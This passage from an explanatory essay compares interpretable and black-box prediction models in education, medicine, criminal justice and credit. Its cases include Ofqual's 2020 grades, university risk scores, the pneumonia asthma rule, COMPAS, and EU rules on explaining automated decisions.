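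For classes of about five or fewer, Ofqual thought past results were too unreliable and used the teacher's grades. For somewhat larger classes, it combined the two methods. If Priya had been in a chemistry class of five, she would have got her A*. This exception was statistically sensible and did not depend on school type, but small classes are more common in private schools, so it favoured their pupils, who more often kept their teachers' generous grades.

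Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. Nearly 40% of the calculated grades were lower than the teachers' grades, and many pupils lost university places. After protests, the government decided on 17 August to give pupils the higher of the two grades. It applied the same rule to the results of GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, which pupils received a few days later.

Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day. Readers could work out from it why a strong pupil at a weak school had lost a grade. No school in Nevada could explain a GRAD score in this way. The report probably helped critics make their case quickly, although the protests would surely have happened anyway, because hundreds of thousands of pupils got their grades on the same morning. It also came too late to prevent the harm. Earlier in the year, the Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual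 two experts, but they would not accept its confidentiality terms.

Ofqual's testing could not have shown whether the grades were fair to individual pupils. Ofqual applied candidate methods to 2019 pupils, whose real grades it knew. There were no teacher rankings for 2019, so it ranked the pupils by their exam marks. The tests therefore left out any mistakes teachers made when ranking their pupils, and such mistakes could lower a pupil's grade.

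Ofqual's formula kept national results close to those of earlier years, which was one of the aims the government had set. It was a reasonable way to estimate how many A grades a large school would have got, but Ofqual was wrong to use an estimate about a group to judge each person in it. A neural network trained on the same school records and rankings would have had the same problem.

### Risk scores at universities

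Many American universities buy their risk scores from companies. EAB's Navigate, one of the best-known products, gives advisers a risk label for each student. Students usually don't see how Navigate assigns the label, and advisers see only part of the process.

In 2021 The Markup used public-records requests to obtain documents about Navigate from several public universities. Feathers reported that some of the models used race as a predictor, and that the documents described its impact as high. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Black men were 3.9 times as likely as White men to be labeled high risk, and Black women 2.8 times as likely as White women. After the report, Texas A&M University said it would stop using race in its model.

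Outsiders could learn this much because the universities were public and, unlike private ones, had to release their records. The documents listed inputs and how often each group received a label. To tell whether the labels were wrong, one would also need to know how many labelled and unlabelled students in each group later left, as in Gándara and colleagues' study of degree completion. The Virginia study suggests that removing race from the inputs may change little.

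Labelling a student wrongly could do lasting damage if it leads an adviser to suggest an easier subject. But universities rarely publish what their advisers do, so observers usually know more about a score's inputs than about its effects.

*Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016) describes Purdue University's Course Signals, which used students' backgrounds and their activity on the learning platform to make a prediction for each course, and showed it to them as a green, amber or red light. A software company later sold the system to other universities. Purdue reported that students who had taken at least two courses that used Course Signals were much more likely to stay at the university than students who had taken none.

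Critics, among them Michael Caulfield and Alfred Essa, pointed out in 2013 that this could happen even if the lights did nothing. Suppose 1,000 students start, 200 leave after the first term, and in each term half of the students take a course with lights, chosen at random. The numbers would be:

| Courses with lights | Students | Still enrolled after the first term | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 200 | 67% |
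| 1 | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 100% |

Students who leave after one term cannot take such a course in the second, so all the students with two courses are students who stayed. A fair comparison would start with students in the same term, some with lights and some without, and follow both groups from then on.

*Can AI Crack the Code on Some of the Biggest Challenges* (Banerji, 2026) reports that principals now use AI to help reduce absence. If absence falls in those schools, there will be the same doubt as in Chicago and at Purdue about whether the software caused the improvement, because schools that buy new software are often trying other things as well.

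Some better evidence that early warnings can help comes from an experiment by Faria and colleagues (2017), cited in *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023), in which an early warning system reduced chronic absence and course failure. The system flagged students using simple thresholds for measures such as absences and failed courses. Staff teams then followed a set process for reviewing the flagged students, choosing help for them and checking whether it worked. Wisconsin's schools had a more sophisticated prediction but no such process. Faria and colleagues' experiment tested the flags and the process together, so it cannot show how much the flags contributed.

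## Evidence from medicine, criminal justice and credit, and the legal duty to explain

Hospitals, courts and lenders were choosing between readable models and black boxes long before most schools bought risk scores. Doctors can sometimes use a clinical trial to decide between them, and lenders in America and Europe have legal duties to explain their decisions. Schools have few trials to draw on, and their legal duties are only now being defined.

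### Pneumonia and the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several American institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression to use on patients.

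The reason was a rule that gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying. It came from another method in the project, which learned if-then rules that people could read but that predicted less well than the networks. The pattern was real because hospitals considered these patients so vulnerable that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

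Testing the model on new patients would not have exposed the problem, because the hospitals had treated those patients the same way. Suppose 200 patients with asthma go to intensive care and 10 die, but 40 would have died at home. A model that gives each of them a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated on the hospital's records. If the hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, 30 more patients could die.

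The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they could not find out what else needed repair. Perhaps pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, and the network had learned that pregnancy was safe. Logistic regression had made the asthma mistake too, but they could correct it by changing the sign of one weight.

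Caruana advises keeping columns such as asthma in the model, although deleting them looks like an easier remedy. A likely reason is that training without the asthma column would shift some of its effect onto related columns, such as wheezing, where nobody would think to look for it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which had 46 facts on each of 14,199 patients. They used a generalized additive model, the "glass-box" type that Koike criticised for its jagged curves, and then added ten pairs of inputs:

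log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Each *f* is a curve or a map that a doctor can look at. The researchers also tried the method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days.

| AUC | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
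| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs did at least as well as the random forest and the boosted trees, apart from a difference of 0.0002 on readmission. The comparison did not include a neural network, but in the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia data set. That would give them an AUC of roughly 0.86, so the additive model closed most of that gap. With 4,352 test patients, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.01, so the order of the models is not reliable. The larger gap, 0.86 against 0.77, came from the other data set, which the 2015 article does not reanalyse, so it is unknown whether an additive model would have closed that gap too.

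The additive model also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. A doctor can see this in the asthma graph and flatten it or redraw it. Other graphs showed a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease, probably for the same reason. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule learner of the 1990s had missed both. So the people who held the network back were right to suspect problems beyond the one their readable model had revealed. A readable model shows only what it has learned itself, and a more accurate model trained on the same records may have learned more. The reader also needs to know enough medicine to see which of the 56 graphs look wrong.

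Whether the asthma pattern is a mistake depends on how the model is used. Caruana notes that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare with the care they normally get. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how patients would fare without that care.

Colleges can easily make the same mistake. Suppose students registered with the disability service get an hour of tutoring a week, and few of them drop out. A model trained on these records will predict that they have a low risk of dropping out. The finance office could use that prediction to forecast next year's enrolment, but if the college used it to decide who gets tutoring, it would take tutoring away from the students who had been benefiting from it. Anyone reading a decision tree with "registered with the disability service" on the low-risk side would have a chance to notice the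 problem.

### A black box that passed a trial

Breast screening shows that a randomized trial can justify using a model nobody can interpret. In Sweden's MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by a commercial neural network. The network gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

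Screening with the network found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 in the usual screening, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings. The share of women called back for a false alarm was almost the same. Finding more cancers is not automatically a benefit, since some would never have harmed anyone, so the researchers also counted the cancers that came to light between screening rounds. Results published in 2026 showed 1.55 of these per thousand women with the network and 1.76 without it. The difference is small, but the trial only had to show that the network's group did no worse.

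The network marks a spot on the image but gives no reason for its score that a radiologist could follow. The trial makes this easier to accept because it measured what happened to patients when radiologists used the network, so the results reflect any tendency to trust it too much. The trial was also fairly safe because a radiologist still looked at every scan. A trial of the pneumonia network might also have exposed the asthma problem, but only through the deaths of patients sent home because of its predictions.

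Such a trial shows that an arrangement works on average for women like those who took part, with the version of the software used at the time. It does not explain why the network gave a particular woman's scan a low score. The nearest equivalent in schools is Faria and colleagues' experiment, but it tested an early warning system that used simple thresholds. If a school wanted to adopt a black box on the same grounds as a screening programme, the vendor would need to run a comparable trial that measured pupils' later results rather than AUC.

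### COMPAS and its simple rivals

COMPAS, the secret formula that American courts use to predict reoffending, has had no such trial. Dressel and Farid (2018) tested whether it predicts better than a much simpler method. They used the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, about 45% of whom were arrested again within two years.

| Method | Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
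| Predict that nobody will be rearrested | none | 55% |
| COMPAS | questionnaire with 137 items | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression | age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |
| Logistic regression | seven facts | 66.6% |
| Support vector machine | seven facts | 65.2% |

The model with two inputs did as well as COMPAS. Neither adding five more inputs nor using a more flexible method improved it, which suggests that the records contained little else that would help prediction. Dressel and Farid also gave people recruited online a short description of each defendant. Groups of twenty, deciding by majority vote, were right 67% of the time. None of these methods is good, since each is wrong for about a third of defendants. But when no method predicts well, a simple model can be among the best, as one would expect from the Rashomon-set argument.

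Angelino and colleagues went further and looked for a model that needs no arithmetic. Their program, CORELS, weighs errors against length, as GOSDT does for trees, and proves that no better rule list exists among the conditions it was given. For the Florida records it produced three rules and a default:

1. If the defendant is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict a new arrest.
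3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three previous offences, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* reports that these rules are as accurate as COMPAS, so they are right about two thirds of the time. The article describes them as using only age and past crimes, but the first rule also uses sex. It predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested again, while the default predicts that a 19-year-old woman with no record will not. Many judges would object to that on principle, and they can do so because they can read the rule.

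The formula's secrecy makes even basic facts about COMPAS hard to establish. Rudin's article points out that with more than 130 factors and a 1% chance of a typing error in each, most questionnaires would contain at least one error. For 130 factors, the probability is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. The company replied to Dressel and Farid that its risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the questionnaire serves other purposes. If so, the chance of an error in the inputs to the risk score would be about 6% at the same error rate. Neither outsiders nor a defendant who suspects a mistake in his own file can check how many inputs the score uses.

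Judges also have to combine the score with what they know themselves. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. A judge who assumes that the score already includes the crime's seriousness will give that seriousness too little weight. An adviser who knows about Ana's hospital stay has the same problem if the college's risk score is secret, because she can't tell whether the score already allows for absences due to illness.

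The best-known criticism of COMPAS concerned race. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica found that among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of White defendants. They also fitted a regression to the scores, in which race still predicted the score after controlling for age and criminal record, and took this as a sign that COMPAS was biased. Rudin objects that this regression was a post-hoc explanation, and perhaps a false one. COMPAS may not use race at all, and race can appear to matter in a linear model when the real formula is nonlinear in age. This is a good objection to the regression, but it does not cast doubt on the gap in error rates, because one can count errors without knowing the formula. A short rule list would not necessarily close that gap, since age and criminal record are related to race in these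 data.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for turning down credit applications since the 1970s, well before most of them used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation require lenders to give applicants the specific reasons or tell them how to get them. Saying only that an applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

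The official commentary on the regulation accepts several ways of picking reasons from a scoring system. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average applicant. Here is an invented example:

| | Applicant's points | Average points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past repayments | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Time at current address | 5 | 20 | −15 |
| Income | 30 | 35 | −5 |

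The lender would name past repayments and time at current address. For a model that adds up points, this calculation is the same as SHAP's. The applicant can check it and knows what would have to change. A lender with a black box has to use a post-hoc method, and as Swamy and colleagues found with student data, the choice of method can change which reasons rank highest. Two refusal letters about the same decision could then give different reasons, and the applicant could not tell which was accurate.

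According to the commentary, a lender must name a factor that affected its decision, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Such a reason is like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, which Clancey could read but not understand. The law helps people find mistakes in their files, but it doesn't require the lender to justify the model.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and it entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice has since ruled on how these rules apply to credit scores.

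In the first case, decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a loan to a German woman after getting her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, because the lender does not know how the agency calculates the score and the agency would not have to disclose it.

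The second case, decided in February 2025, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A description of how far the result would have changed with different data might be enough, but a complex formula would not. If Dun & Bradstreet considers some of the information a trade secret, it must still give it to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

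Both rulings would matter to a European university that bought risk scores. If it refused places to applicants mainly because of a vendor's score, the vendor could probably not avoid its duties by saying that the university decides. An invitation to tutoring is different because it hardly affects a student as seriously as a refused loan. In the Austrian ruling, the court asked for an intelligible account of a decision, not a readable model, though a readable model makes the account easier to give and to check. Publishing a regression's weights would not satisfy the ruling if the student could not make sense of them, but a counterfactual for a black box might, such as telling Ana that she would not have been flagged if she had handed in two of her overdue assignments.

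### What the EU AI Act asks of schools

The EU AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Among the reasons for it, the European Commission's *AI Act* mentions that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision or prediction. The Act does not ban such systems from education. It classes some uses as high-risk and attaches duties to them. Limante (2026), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*, lists four, which cover systems intended to:

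- decide on access or admission to an institution, or assign people to one
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assess the level of education that a person will receive or be able to access
- monitor students for forbidden behaviour during tests

(The Act separately prohibits systems that infer students' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. A dropout model could not legally use a "boredom" score from a webcam.)

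The company that supplies a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for a school to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limits and known risks. The company must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The school must assign this oversight to staff with suitable training, keep the system's logs and tell students that it is using the system on them. Public bodies must also assess the effect on people's rights before they use the system.

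A student seriously affected by such a decision can ask the school for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right comes closest to the question that Hooshyar and Yang imagined a student asking, but it covers the decision rather than the inner workings of the model. A school could tell a student that an admissions score counted for half, that hers was low mainly because of her mathematics grade, and that a committee then rejected her. The Act leaves open whether a SHAP chart is accurate enough to support the claim about her mathematics grade.

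These duties apply to symbolic models but do not require their use. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, lists "Symbolic AI and expert systems" alongside machine learning in a list of technologies for the bodies that check high-risk systems. The Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so Chicago's two conditions would probably not count as AI. The same may be true of a formula like England's in 2020, although it determined far more than most neural networks in schools do.

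In the amending law, the Parliament and Council also postponed the duties for high-risk uses in education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Suppliers therefore have no agreed standard yet for how transparent a system must be.

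The duties do not apply to a system that is put on the market before December 2027 unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. State schools and universities may therefore have almost three extra years with software they already own, and a private college might never have to replace its system. The timing of the right to an explanation is less clear. The amending law does not postpone this right, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those do not apply until December 2027. A student would probably find it hard to rely on the right before then.

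### Whether dropout prediction counts

Neither the Act nor the education examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) mention dropout prediction. Del Pozzo Schneider and Pandit had asked the Commission for clarification in their 2025 *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation*, saying that the scope of the high-risk criteria was uncertain and using education as their main example. The draft helps somewhat by excluding from the high-risk group learning analytics platforms that track students' engagement and progress and inform teachers, because they do not make final decisions about a student's path. A typical early warning system, which gives advisers a list of students to call, looks very similar to these platforms.

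The classification depends on the intended use, so the same score could become high-risk without any change to the model. A college that used the score to decide who may progress to the next year would be assessing the level of education a student can access. The draft's example of automated scholarship decisions suggests that using the score to award scholarships would count as deciding access. Extra support is harder to classify. In the draft, a high-risk placement system may recommend reading support for a student with dyslexia, yet a learning companion that gives such students similar help is exempt. A system that rations tutoring places could be high-risk or exempt.

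Suppliers are also exempt from the duties for listed systems that do only minor or preparatory work, unless those systems profile people. A dropout score is profiling because it evaluates a student from personal data, so a supplier whose product has a listed use cannot avoid the duties by calling the score preparation for a human decision. However, profiling alone does not put a use on the list.

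The draft treats tutoring software similarly. It exempts systems that adjust the difficulty of exercises, which is what Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Deep Knowledge Tracing mostly do, but counts a learning assistant as high-risk if teachers use its end-of-unit reports when they decide on grades. All the duties would therefore apply to a four-parameter model whose mastery estimates fed into Mia's final mark, and none to a neural network that picks her next fractions exercise. This seems sensible, since a wrong exercise would waste a few minutes of her time. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says that its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

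### How the fields differ

| | Data | How people learn whether the prediction was right | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | images | tests within weeks, and later cancers within a few years | the radiologist who reads the scan |
| Pneumonia admissions | table of measurements | within weeks, but treatment changes the result | the doctor |
| Bail and sentencing | questionnaire and criminal record | over years, and only through arrests | the defendant and a lawyer, in court |
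| Credit | table of financial records | over years, and only for people who got the loan | the applicant, with a legal right to reasons |
| Dropout | school records, sometimes clicks | after months or years, and help changes the result | the adviser, or the student if anyone tells them |

Neural networks have their clearest advantage with images such as mammograms, while criminal justice and credit mostly use tabular data. Simple models predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, and additive models were nearly as accurate as the best models on hospital records. These results give a school with similar tables little reason to expect a large gain from a black box. Essays and recordings of lessons are more like mammograms, so neural networks may have a larger advantage with them.

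Lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, and courts cannot observe what a defendant in custody would have done if released. A college has the advantage of learning whether each student stays, but the help it gives makes that outcome harder to interpret. If an adviser calls a flagged student and the student stays, the flag may have been wrong, or the call may have worked. The asthma rule arose from a similar problem, because the recorded outcomes reflected the treatment patients had received. To separate the two explanations, a college would have to leave some flagged students without a call, ideally chosen at random. This is easier to defend when the college has too few advisers to call everyone.

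A right to contest a decision is also of little use to people who lack the information to exercise it. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because the formula was secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld his sentence, ruling that judges may consider such scores if they do not rely on them alone and receive a written warning about their limits. Unlike Loomis, students with a risk label often do not know they have one and have no lawyer.
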